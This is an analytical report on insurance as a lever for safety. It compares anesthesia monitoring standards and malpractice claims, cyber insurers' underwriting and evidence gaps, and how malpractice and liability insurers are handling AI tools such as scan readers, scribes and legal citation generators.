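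In 94 cases, the anesthesiologist had put the breathing tube into the esophagus, which leads to the stomach, instead of the windpipe. The usual check was to listen for breath sounds with a stethoscope. In 48 percent of the cases where the records showed that someone had done so, the check had wrongly indicated that the tube was in the windpipe.

Two new devices could catch such mistakes. A *pulse oximeter* shines light through the skin, usually on a finger, to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A *capnograph* measures carbon dioxide in the air a patient breathes out, and its reading soon drops to nearly zero if the breathing tube is in the esophagus.

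*Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (Tinker, Dull and colleagues, 1989) reports a review of 1,175 claims from 17 insurers. Reviewers judged whether any monitor available at the time of the review would have prevented the injury, even if it was not available at the time of the operation. They had enough information to decide in 1,097 cases and judged that monitoring would have prevented the injury in 31.5 percent of them. They thought that an oximeter and a capnograph together could have prevented 93 percent of those preventable injuries.

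Preventable injuries were more severe than the others and led to larger payments. On the insurance industry's severity scale, which runs from 0 for no injury to 9 for death, the median preventable case scored 9 and the median for the rest was 5. Payments for preventable cases were 11 times as high. If that ratio holds for average payments, the preventable third of cases accounted for about five-sixths of the money. An insurer that saw these figures would have had a strong financial reason to want monitors in operating rooms.

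These estimates probably overstate how much the monitors would have helped. The reviewers knew how each case had ended and were imagining an operation in which the device worked and someone reacted in time. They also saw only operations that had led to a claim, with no comparison group of similar patients.

### One insurer's losses, then everyone's

The first monitoring standards predate both of these studies and grew out of a single insurer's losses. Harvard's teaching hospitals insured their doctors through their own company, CRICO. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) reports that anesthesiologists were 3 percent of the faculty but accounted for more than 12 percent of malpractice payouts. *From the Literature* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) explains that CRICO's questions about whether the worst accidents were preventable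 led the anesthesia department to set up a committee. Holzer, an executive of the Harvard insurance program, writes in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* (1989) that the resulting standards drew partly on 13 years of loss records.

Harvard adopted the standards in March 1985 and made them mandatory at nine hospitals. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) notes that the department had expected resistance and met none. Eichhorn, who chaired the committee, took the standards to the ASA, which used them as the template for its national standards in October 1986.

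Most of the ASA's rules concerned attention more than equipment. Qualified staff had to stay in the room throughout the anesthetic, which some had not been doing, and measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. Ventilators needed an alarm that would sound if they came loose from the patient. At first, the ASA only "encouraged" oximeters and capnographs. Eichhorn reported at the time that the committee thought it impractical to require such expensive equipment and wondered whether manufacturers could supply enough of it. The ASA made oximeters mandatory in 1989 and capnographs later.

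The pooled files contributed to these later requirements. Cheney says that the ASA's standards committee considered the project's findings on breathing when it decided to require the devices, and that no other substantive national evidence existed then. But he doesn't claim that the committee would have decided differently without those findings.

The ASA deliberately called its rules standards of care. Eichhorn says this meant that a doctor who willfully ignored them and injured a patient was certain to lose the lawsuit. The doctor's insurer would have to pay, so the standards gave insurers a new reason to care whether their policyholders complied.

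### Discounts for using the monitors

Insurers soon began charging less to doctors who followed the standards. In 1987 the Massachusetts Joint Underwriting Association, then one of the state's two main malpractice insurers, offered a discount to anesthesiologists who agreed to follow them and to use oximeters and capnographs where appropriate. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) gives the association's prices for doctors in the program. The table shows them for *occurrence* policies, which cover any injury that happens during the policy year, no matter when the patient sues.

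| Policy year starting | Specialty factor | Premium before discount | Premium after 20 percent discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988, old rating | 5.0 | $24,268 | |
| July 1988 | 4.0 | $20,210 | $16,168 |
| July 1989 | 3.5 | $20,088 | $16,070 |
| July 1990 | 3.0 | $17,219 | $13,775 |

By 1990, a doctor in the program paid 43 percent less than the 1988 price. Insurers in other states followed. A Texas insurer offered a 6 percent discount in 1987 and raised it to 25 percent by 1990. A Louisiana insurer required oximeters and gave a 20 percent discount.

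One anesthesiologist's claims history may take many years to become informative, but an insurer can ask immediately whether that anesthesiologist uses a capnograph. This practice condition comes closer to a certificate of fitness than an ordinary malpractice premium does, although it certifies how the doctor works rather than how skilled the doctor is.

Insurers relied heavily on doctors' word. Massachusetts doctors got the discount for agreeing to use the monitors, while an Alabama insurer also required its doctors to agree to document their use. A doctor who broke the agreement would probably go unnoticed until a patient sued and the anesthesia record became part of a claims file. Pierce (1987), in *Good News and Bad News on Safety*, complained that some anesthesiologists still used no monitoring instruments and often left patients alone on a ventilator.

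The discounts may not have been essential either. Turpin reports that a Colorado insurer issued safety guidelines without requiring doctors to follow them or rewarding those who did. Its anesthesia claims also fell, and it credited the guidelines.

### Did the standards make anesthesia safer?

The early results looked very good. According to Pierce, Harvard's hospitals had no major anesthesia catastrophes during surgery in about 280,000 anesthetics after August 1985. The Massachusetts association received 27 claims for major injuries from lack of oxygen in the 18 months before the end of 1986, and none in 1988.

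The Massachusetts figures may overstate the program's effect. Turpin gives the association's earlier average as only six to eight such claims a year, less than half the rate Pierce implies. The drop also came very quickly. Patients are slow to sue, so many of the claims they filed in 1988 should have come from operations before the program could have had much effect. Turpin adds that none of the six claims from the second half of 1987 involved a doctor in the program, but the doctors who joined first may already have been the most careful.

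Anesthesiologists' claims had also started to improve before the ASA adopted any standards. *Anesthesia Claims Decrease* (Wood, 1986) reports that anesthesiologists insured by St. Paul, a large national insurer, had claims 39 percent more often than the average doctor in 1979. By 1985 the gap was 4.7 percent, and St. Paul had cut their specialty factor from 5.0 to 4.0. *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* (Sabella) reports that California anesthesiologists paid 58 percent more for insurance than the average doctor in 1976 and 17 percent less in 1987. Sabella's company was only then writing the ASA standards into its policies.

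Wood's data are more compatible with the monitors having made injuries less severe. St. Paul's anesthesia claims were still unusually expensive in 1986. By 1989, Pierce reports, anesthesia made up 3.5 percent of the insurer's claims and 3.6 percent of its costs, so the average anesthesia claim cost about as much as the insurer's average claim. Pierce largely credited the standards and monitors, but acknowledged that others pointed to better training, better-run departments and a growing interest in preventing accidents.

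Eichhorn treats the fall in premiums as a form of proof, arguing that actuaries don't lower premiums out of charity. Harvard's anesthesiologists paid 66 percent less in 1991 than in 1986. But cutting their specialty factor from 5.0 to 3.0, as CRICO had done by 1989, would lower a premium by only 40 percent. Some of the remaining fall had nothing to do with anesthesia, because Harvard's program cut prices for every specialty in 1989, as Holzer notes.

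It is also unclear how far deaths fell. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an influential US advisory body, said that anesthesia deaths had dropped from 2 per 10,000 anesthetics in the 1980s to about 1 per 200,000 or 300,000. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, reviewed death rates published since the 1960s and found too little evidence for such a decline. Lagasse also found that errors by anesthesia providers contributed to about one death per 13,000 anesthetics at two hospital networks in the 1990s. The Institute's much lower figure seems to come from a study that counted only deaths caused solely by anesthesia, during surgery, in fairly healthy patients. Comparing it with a broader count from the 1980s would make the improvement look far larger than it was.

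A later review of 33 studies, *Mortality in anesthesia* (2009), did find that anesthesia-related deaths had declined in Brazil and worldwide. Even a flat death rate could hide progress, because safer anesthesia lets surgeons operate on sicker patients.

The strongest evidence against the monitors comes from randomized trials. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014), a Cochrane review, covers five trials with 22,992 patients, 20,802 of them in a single Danish trial. Staff with oximeters diagnosed low oxygen in 7.9 percent of patients, compared with 0.4 percent in the control group, and gave more oxygen in response, but their patients fared no better. Complications occurred in 10 percent of patients with oximeters and 9.4 percent of those without, and 1.1 percent and 1.0 percent, respectively, died in hospital. Three deaths in the oximeter group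 and four in the control group were possibly related to anesthesia.

The usual reply is that such trials are too small to detect the most serious accidents. According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Moller, whose group ran the Danish trial, accepted that measuring the effect on the most serious outcomes would take many times more patients.

*Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring* (Whitcher, Ream and colleagues, 1988) used insurance data to estimate that preventable serious injuries occur in at least 1.5 of every 10,000 anesthetics. At that rate, the 10,490 patients in the Danish control group should have had roughly one or two, so the trial could hardly have detected a benefit even if oximeters prevented every such injury. A trial would need more than 600,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the rate. The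 Danish trial is good evidence that oximeters don't noticeably reduce common complications, but it was too small to show whether they prevent the rare, serious injuries that made anesthesiologists so expensive to insure. It also tested oximeters alone, while the standards combined several monitors with a rule against leaving the room.

The best evidence that the standards worked may be the change in what patients sued over. Deaths and brain damage fell from 56 percent of claims in the 1970s to 31 percent in the early 1990s. Cheney warns that an increase in minor claims could produce the same change. But among claims for deaths and brain damage, the share due to inadequate ventilation fell, and the share due to tubes placed in the esophagus fell by less. The share due to difficulty inserting a tube, which a monitor does little to prevent, stayed about the same. Better training or a general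 drop in lawsuits would not obviously produce that pattern. The standards probably prevented some catastrophic injuries, but nobody knows how many.

### Why it worked in anesthesia

Anesthesiologists' problem was unusually fixable because a large share of the worst injuries to their patients came from a lack of oxygen, and two devices could warn of most of these in time. Oximeters seemed expensive in 1986, but one could protect every patient in an operating room for years, while a single breathing-related claim typically cost $200,000. The claims files were much less help with nerve injuries. Cheney found that most injuries to two of the arm's main nerves happened even though staff seemed to have positioned and padded the patient properly. Nobody knew how to prevent them, and nerve injuries remained a fairly constant share of claims.

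Because the ASA owned both the project and the standards, insurers could share their files without exposing themselves or their clients, and anesthesiologists were following rules set by colleagues instead of by the companies that set their premiums. Insurers could then reward compliance with standards that already existed. Other specialties asked the Massachusetts association for similar discounts, but Turpin says it accepted only anesthesiology as a test case. PSQH's *Letter To The Editor* reports that CRICO later extended the approach by charging anesthesiologists 35 percent less if they took part in simulation training and a few shorter activities, and that it offered similar incentives to obstetricians and surgeons.

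A shared file of claims over AI scan readers could include a log of every scan the software read, even those that caused no trouble. The Closed Claims Project had no such record. But claims would be slow to arrive. Cheney says an anesthesia claim usually took about five years from the injury to reach the database. That delay did little harm, because a misplaced breathing tube was as dangerous in 1989 as in 1974, and a capnograph would have caught it in either year. By the time a claim over a missed brain bleed closed, the clinic would probably have replaced the software version that missed it. The file might still reveal lasting problems in how radiologists use such software, such as trusting it too readily.

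## Cyber insurance: what insurers did and did not verify

Insurers have sold standalone cyber policies since the 1990s (Woods and Wolff, 2024), so they have decades of experience covering technology that can change before a claim about it closes. If criminals break into the clinic's computers and copy its patient records, a cyber policy typically pays to investigate the break-in and notify the patients, and it covers the clinic if they sue.

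The American cyber insurance market grew largely out of lawsuits over stolen data. In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to report thefts of personal information, and people who learned that their data had been stolen could sue. By 2015, companies that suffered a breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people, according to a Ponemon Institute study cited in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

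In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting to find out how to make the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked and lower premiums for companies that used them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers. They also expected insurers to update their requirements faster than an agency could write a rule.

### Asking instead of checking

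In much of this market, insurers must file their application forms and pricing formulas with state regulators. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) collected 235 filings from California, New York and Pennsylvania for *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*. The filings contained 34 different questionnaires, with a median of 26 questions. Most included questions about defenses such as firewalls and encryption, but they focused more on how much sensitive data the applicant held. Insurers asked whether the applicant had a written security policy but generally not what it said. Only one questionnaire included a question about how much the applicant spent on security.

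Even an honest answer could mislead an insurer. *Multi-factor authentication* (MFA) requires users to prove who they are with a password and a second method, such as a code from a phone. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company can truthfully say it uses MFA even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts.

An insurer could have sent an expert to inspect a company's security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that many insurers kept relying on questionnaires because they feared losing clients to competitors.

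### Prices from size, sector and a few answers

Many insurers told regulators that they had little data for setting prices. One had seen no claims in three years. Another used loss trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage pension and benefit plans, because it expected cyber losses to develop similarly. Others looked at what their competitors charged.

Of the 69 pricing formulas that Romanosky and colleagues found, 19 charged a flat rate, though four of these allowed for broad hazard groups. An earlier presentation of the research, *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, includes an example for small businesses. The insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.2 percent and the average cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. The expected loss made up 65 percent of the $153 premium, which was the same regardless of a business's security.

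The other 50 formulas started from a base price and adjusted it. In one example, $1 million of cover cost $5,000 for a company with assets of up to $100 million, and $45,000 for a company with about a thousand times as much in assets. Raising the limit to $5 million roughly tripled the price. Another table in the presentation adds 20 percent for health care companies. At these rates, the clinic would pay about $17,900 for a $5 million limit.

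In 39 of the 50 formulas, answers about security also affected the price. One California insurer took 10 to 20 percent off if the applicant had a written security policy and reviewed it every year, and added 10 to 20 percent if it did neither. If the clinic's insurer did the same, the premium could range from $14,300 to $21,500, depending on whether the clinic had such a policy and reviewed it every year.

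Schwarcz and Wolff therefore seem to exaggerate when they write that most insurers simply price by revenue and industry. More than half of the filed formulas included adjustments for security. But the filings don't show how often underwriters used those adjustments, and a discount for an unchecked answer mainly rewards the applicant for giving that answer. The formulas also don't cover surplus lines policies, which may be a sizeable part of the market.

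### Claims that came without explanations

A cyber insurer might pay for a break-in without learning how the attackers got in, because the victim's lawyers didn't want anyone to write it down. Anesthesiologists, by contrast, could learn from malpractice files how their patients had been injured.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. American courts generally let clients keep their lawyers' advice secret from the other side in a lawsuit, and this protection can extend to an investigator the lawyer hires. After a cyberattack, lawyers therefore try to run the investigation themselves. They often tell investigators not to recommend improvements and, increasingly, not to write a final report. They routinely refuse to give insurers anything in writing, because sharing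 a document could forfeit the protection.

Some lawyers told the researchers that spoken briefings were good enough. One investigator objected that a client might need to block 7,000 internet addresses, which is too many to read aloud.

Insurers helped create this problem by bringing in lawyers early. They started doing so because legal costs were a large part of early claims, and they continued when other kinds of attack became more common. One investigator said that the emergency numbers on many cyber policies go straight to a law firm. Involving lawyers early may have made lawsuits easier to defend, but it also kept insurers from learning which security measures had failed.

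Insurers also lacked complete records of past attacks, because companies had to report thefts of personal data but could keep quiet about most other incidents. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers kept their own claims data private, and major insurers did not set up CyberAcuView, which pools and analyzes that data, until 2021. Even complete records would have become outdated, because attackers change their methods when companies improve their defenses.

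### What changed after the ransomware losses

In a *ransomware* attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. Insurers had focused on how many personal records an applicant held, which made sense when most claims were about stolen data. A factory with few customer records could look low-risk by that measure but still pay a large ransom to restart its machines.

Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) reports that US cyber premiums outside surplus lines reached $4.6 billion in 2021, more than twice the 2019 figure. Insurers also changed how they chose clients, but still without much evidence. One insurer told Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods that the new approach came "from my understanding and not from real data."

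Insurers began to refuse applicants who lacked certain defenses. Questions about two-factor authentication were fairly uncommon in the filings up to 2017 that Romanosky and colleagues studied. By 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan was calling some security controls a minimum requirement for cover (*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*). Multi-factor authentication (MFA) became standard, as did endpoint detection, which is software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Trout and colleagues think that insurers might have spread MFA much earlier, and reduced the ransomware surge, if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed them to set minimum requirements. Individual insurers had been competing too hard for clients to insist on such requirements themselves.

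Some insurers also started to scan the parts of clients' networks that anyone on the internet can reach, looking for known flaws such as a server that lacks a security update. Coalition, a US cyber insurer, does this continuously for all its policyholders and alerts them to problems. A scan would find the clinic's outdated server whatever the clinic had written on its application, but it would probably not reveal whether every employee used MFA.

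*The Future of Cyber Insurance* (Bobbert, 2026) cites recent studies in which only 6 to 35 percent of assessments measured a company's technical maturity, while most focused on documentation.

### Whether the required defenses reduce claims

The fullest collection of evidence is a May 2024 presentation to state insurance regulators, in NAIC's *Cybersecurity (H) Working Group* (2024). The presenters were Sezaneh Seymour of Coalition and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh, one of the researchers who had interviewed the breach lawyers. They list seven studies comparing companies' defenses with their later claims or security incidents. Insurers, brokers and security-rating companies produced all seven, and all had a commercial interest in the results.

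These are some of the findings they present, including a few from newer reports:

| Study | Companies with | Chance of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition, 2023 | One unresolved critical flaw | 33 percent higher |
| Coalition, 2024 | Remote desktop access exposed to the internet | 2.5 times as high |
| Coalition, 2024 | A Cisco ASA security device exposed to the internet | 4.7 times as high |
| Marsh, 2023 | Systems "hardened" against attack | 5.58 times lower |

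Claims are rare enough that an insurer needs many clients to see such differences. At-Bay, another cyber insurer, found that 0.19 percent of companies running their own Microsoft Exchange email servers made a claim, compared with 0.07 percent of those using Google's cloud email.

The results for MFA, the best-known requirement, are puzzling. Seymour and Woods cite a study in which MFA reduced account takeovers by more than 98 percent when attackers already had the password. Yet in Marsh's 2023 study, MFA was associated with the smallest reduction in claims of the 11 defenses compared.

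Incomplete installation may explain some of this. If a company with 200 accounts turns on MFA for 190 of them, an attacker with the password to any of the other ten can still get in. The quality of the MFA also matters. Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan research finds cyber incident response planning reduces breach likelihood* reports that companies whose MFA could resist phishing had a 9 percent lower chance of a breach than those with weaker versions. The same research found that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident.

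Insurers' own decisions also distort the comparison. Seymour and Woods note that once an insurer discovers that a defense matters, it starts to require that defense or turns away companies without it. The few clients still without MFA may then be unusual companies that the insurer accepted because they looked safe in other ways. As a result, a very effective requirement could look useless in the claims data.

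None of these comparisons shows that insurers' requirements prevented attacks. A company that installs updates within a week probably also has competent staff and a decent budget, either of which could explain its lower claims. Seymour and Woods say that an insurer can price risk from correlations alone, but needs to know what causes claims before it offers discounts for particular defenses.

A certificate can also rest on a correlation. If companies with exposed Cisco devices make more claims, a hospital choosing between two suppliers has reason to prefer the one without such a device, even if the device is harmless and only a sign of neglect. Coalition says in its presentation that more people now believe a cyber policy can indicate that a company has met basic security standards, and that regulators should take notice. Coalition sells such policies, but the claim is more plausible than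 it was in 2017, when an applicant could often get cover by filling in a form.

### Should anyone rely on insurers to make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff use this history to argue against relying on legal liability to make AI safe. If lawmakers require AI companies to pay for more of the harm their systems cause, the companies will buy insurance, and insurers will have to decide which precautions to reward. Cyber insurers struggled to do this for two decades, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder in most cases. Companies seldom have to report AI failures, the systems change quickly, and experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

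They predict that insurers would fall back on pricing by revenue and sector, so a company that spent more on safety would not get a lower premium. Insurers could also reduce payouts without preventing harm, by bringing in lawyers or demanding token safeguards. Because a failure in one widely used model could affect many clients at once, insurers would probably limit how much cover they sold.

Some of this seems too pessimistic. Trout and colleagues report that insurance pays only 28 percent of an insured company's losses in the average breach, so companies have reasons to prevent attacks even if their premiums never change. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. An insurer could require access controls before experts agree on anything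 more difficult.

Schwarcz and Wolff make exceptions for AI whose failures are easier to observe. They expect insurers to do better with self-driving cars, because crashes are hard to hide. They also mention that a few insurers have guaranteed the performance of narrow AI products for years. The clinic's scan reader is more like these products than like a general-purpose agent, because it does one job and doctors can often find out later whether it was right.

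In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout (2026) says that complaints about missing claims data are misplaced, because every new risk lacks such data. An insurer can test a live AI system cheaply by trying to make it fail, which nobody could do with an early nuclear power plant. Trout considers the speed of change a more serious problem, but thinks cyber insurers have recently begun to cope with it through continuous scanning and shared requirements such as multi-factor authentication. Trout works for an AI insurer, but finished the underlying research before joining it.

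Trout's comparison with vulnerability scanning is only partly convincing. Scanners can detect software flaws because public bodies have spent decades cataloguing them, a point Seymour and Woods raise when they ask why updates work so well. To check the clinic's scan reader, an insurer would have to run it on scans with known diagnoses, which would require the developer's or the clinic's cooperation.

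Schwarcz and Wolff say many insurers still depend on questionnaires, while Trout says insurers now scan their clients' systems. Both are probably right about different insurers, and a survey could show which practice covers more of the market. Better data could also show whether required controls have reduced attacks, but the available studies can't. The Geneva Association (2026), which represents insurers' own thinking, still calls cyber insurance an "under-realised" way of governing risk.

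Trout differs more deeply with Schwarcz and Wolff over what would count as success. Trout observes that cyber insurance is profitable and that insurers have kept claims well under control as a share of premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff could accept this, because they already grant that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent. An insurer that pays $70 in claims for every $100 in premiums can reduce that to $35 by doubling its prices, without preventing a single attack. Schwarcz and Wolff consider insurance successful only if it gives individual companies a reason to become safer.

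Trout argues that even crude prices can do some good, because premiums rise as a company does more business, which discourages the industry from expanding recklessly. But a premium based on revenue won't change if a clinic starts sending every scan through its AI system and its revenue stays the same. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers also track how much their clients use AI.

Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have sometimes paid lawyers to hide evidence that could have prevented the next attack. All three support laws that make companies disclose more. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

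## Doctors and lawyers who use AI: what insurers ask, cover and exclude

If a radiologist relied on AI and missed a bleed, an ordinary malpractice policy would probably still pay, because it covers the radiologist's professional work and the patient would usually sue over that work. In *AI Brings New Insurance Concerns for Healthcare Providers* (2023), the law firm Covington observed that insurers hadn't yet revised malpractice policies for AI, and thought those policies might still cover AI mistakes that resembled human ones. In a survey that Covington cites, doctors' greatest concern about AI tools was whether their malpractice insurance would cover them.

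Much of the cover businesses have for AI is silent. The Geneva Association (2025) surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, and more than 60 percent of the medium-sized and large firms believed they were already insured for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Another law firm, Fenwick, says in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that silent cover is quickly disappearing from the policies companies buy for technology errors, lawsuits against directors and employment disputes. Malpractice insurers have so far been slower to remove it.

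### What malpractice insurers tell doctors

The Doctors Company, the largest US malpractice insurer owned by doctors, had no AI exclusion in October 2025. Its chief operating officer, Deepika Srivastava, told Medical Economics, in *AI on Trial* (2025), that it would defend a doctor if AI played a role in a claim, and "potentially indemnify" the doctor too. Defending means paying for the lawyers, while indemnifying means paying the settlement or award. The second promise is weaker, but no insurer promises to pay every claim it defends. The company took much the same position in a February 2026 video, *How Is AI Changing Malpractice Insurance and Risk?*

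That position now matters to more doctors. In July 2026, ProAssurance's *A Tribute to What’s Next* announced that The Doctors Company had finished buying ProAssurance, another national malpractice insurer.

Srivastava said that some other insurers were adding riders (amendments to a policy) or selling separate AI cover to practices that rely heavily on AI. Some of these policies may treat FDA-approved tools differently from experimental ones. Such a policy might cover the clinic's scan reader but not a general chatbot that a radiologist consults about a difficult case. This would separate good products from doubtful ones better than silent cover does, but insurers would be relying mostly on the FDA's judgment. It would also be little help with software that the FDA doesn't review, which can include AI scribes, which listen to a patient's visit and draft the doctor's notes.

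Insurers offer plenty of advice about AI scribes. The Doctors Company's *Artificial Intelligence Resources* includes a checklist for scribes from August 2026 and a broader one for AI tools from September. These are suggestions, so a doctor who ignores them apparently keeps the same cover at the same price. Advice may still do some good, since anesthesia claims fell in Colorado after an insurer issued guidelines that it didn't enforce. But if an insurer only gives advice, a hospital can't tell from a doctor's policy whether the doctor follows it.

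Some of the advice also seems to protect the insurer more clearly than the patient. ProAssurance's *AI in Healthcare* (2025) recommends obtaining patients' consent, training staff and setting rules for destroying audio recordings. It says there is little reason to keep a recording once the doctor's note is in the medical record, because any inconsistency between the two could ruin an otherwise defensible case. Deleting recordings may also protect patients' privacy, but if an AI scribe put the wrong dose in the note, the recording would be the best evidence of what went wrong. Without recordings, malpractice insurers could learn as little about how scribes fail as cyber insurers learned about break-ins after lawyers discouraged written reports.

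### Beazley's questions for digital health firms

Beazley, which insures companies that provide health care online, has introduced a supplemental AI questionnaire for applicants, according to its report *Digital health at an inflection point* (2026). It is also developing underwriting guidelines and affirmative cover that will explicitly address AI used in diagnosis, prescribing and treatment. CSIS says Beazley's underwriters ask about AI governance as a condition of cover. Beazley already insures some treatment that AI provides without a human overseeing it at the time.

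Its clients are likely to need this cover. In March 2026 Beazley surveyed 600 executives of digital health and wellness firms in North America, Europe and Singapore. Of these, 81 percent planned to start or expand their use of generative AI in treatment over the next year, and 77 percent planned the same for AI in diagnosis. As Rosanes (2026) notes in *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it*, Beazley sells this insurance and has a commercial interest in the findings.

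Beazley's claims are more useful than the survey for deciding what to ask. Over the past ten years, medical negligence was both the most frequent and the most expensive cause of loss in its health care business, and improper supervision came second on both measures. The executives surveyed worried more about cyberattacks and complaints that they had misrepresented their treatments or qualifications. An insurer that asks who supervises an AI system is asking about a problem that has already cost it a lot of money. But most of those ten years came before the current generation of AI, so the ranking can't show how often AI was at fault.

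Beazley reports a growing number of claims linked to AI errors, especially when information gets lost or misunderstood. Keri Marmorek, who leads one of its health care claims teams, says chatbots and patient portals are already affecting claims because patients may not realize they aren't communicating with a person. These are mostly administrative tools, which the FDA may never review, so an insurer could be among the first to notice a pattern.

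Questionnaires about AI have the same weakness as cyber questionnaires. An online clinic can truthfully answer that a doctor reviews every prescription its AI proposes, even if the doctor approves 200 an hour. An insurer would learn more by asking how many proposals the doctor rejected last month. If the doctor rejected none out of 10,000, either the AI is remarkably good or the doctor isn't really checking its proposals.

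Many insurers don't yet send clients questionnaires about AI. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market by the market's trade association, which found that underwriters collected little data on how clients use AI. The association said insurers' opinions about AI were mostly not based on data.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers' best-known AI mistakes are unusually easy to find because they appear in court filings. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited nonexistent decisions generated by ChatGPT. Their client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight. The judge dismissed his case the same day because he had sued too late. In a 2025 English case, the claimant's side cited 45 authorities in a claim for about £90 million against Qatar National Bank, and 18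 of them didn't exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI, and his solicitor hadn't checked it.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. By October 2025 it listed more than 400, and he was finding several more a day. Even at two a day, the total would have passed 1,000 by autumn 2026.

These decisions are a poor guide to what insurers will pay. Many involve people who represented themselves and so had no malpractice insurer. American policies also commonly exclude fines and other court sanctions. The insurer has to pay for a lawyer's invented citation mainly if the client sues and can show that the mistake lost them money, for example because they lost a case they should have won. Mata could hardly have shown this, since no real citation would have made his lawsuit timely. A firm could therefore file invented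 citations repeatedly without its insurer paying much more than the cost of defending complaints.

Some insurers now ask law firms at renewal whether they allow generative AI, whether they have a written policy on it and who checks the output. A written policy may not distinguish one firm from another, because lawyers already had a duty to check their citations before ChatGPT existed. But court filings are generally public, so an insurer could check for itself by running a sample of a firm's briefs through a citation checker, much as cyber insurers scan a client's network for outdated servers. This would catch invented cases but not a badly drafted contract or a missed clause, either of which could cost a client far more.

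Whether an insurer can keep AI out of legal work depends heavily on where the lawyer practices. Most US states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, although many clients require it. England requires it of every solicitors' firm, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority lets insurers exclude only a short list of things from the compulsory policy. The use of AI isn't on that list, so an insurer that distrusts a firm's software can charge more or refuse to insure the firm, but it can't sell the firm a policy that excludes AI.

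In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized Garfield, the first law firm it had approved to provide legal services mainly through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The SRA wanted to know how the firm would check the AI's work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield's system doesn't propose case law, because of the risk of invented citations, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces.

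Garfield also needed the same compulsory insurance as other firms, which for a law firm organized as a company means at least £3 million per claim, 300 times the largest debt Garfield handles. An insurer's refusal would have kept Garfield from opening, so this is a much clearer case of an insurer acting as gatekeeper than a hospital's request for proof of cover. Still, the known safeguards are the ones the SRA asked about. Garfield's insurance shows that an insurer was willing to cover claims over small debts at some price, but it may show little about the quality of Garfield's software.

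### What the new exclusions remove

Outside professional liability, American insurers have been preparing to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional *endorsements*, or additions to a policy, for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes what each removes:

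| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

*Personal and advertising injury* includes things like libel and copyright infringement in an advertisement.

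General liability insurance mostly covers everyday accidents and disputes, such as a visitor slipping on the clinic's wet floor. It usually excludes professional services, which is why the clinic has a separate malpractice policy. If the clinic's general liability insurer adds CG 40 47, the malpractice policy doesn't change and still covers missed bleeds. But the clinic might lose its general liability cover for claims that its AI-written marketing defamed a competitor.

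CG 35 08 could matter more to patients because it applies to companies' insurance against injuries caused by their products. The developer of the clinic's scan reader could lose cover for the injuries that doctors want AI companies to insure against.

That depends partly on whether a scan reader counts as generative AI. ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses," including text, images, audio, video or code. A program that drafts letters clearly fits. A scan reader that only marks scans "bleed" or "no bleed" doesn't create content in the ordinary sense, but an insurer could argue that the mark is a response. The developer might not know which reading is right until a court decides.

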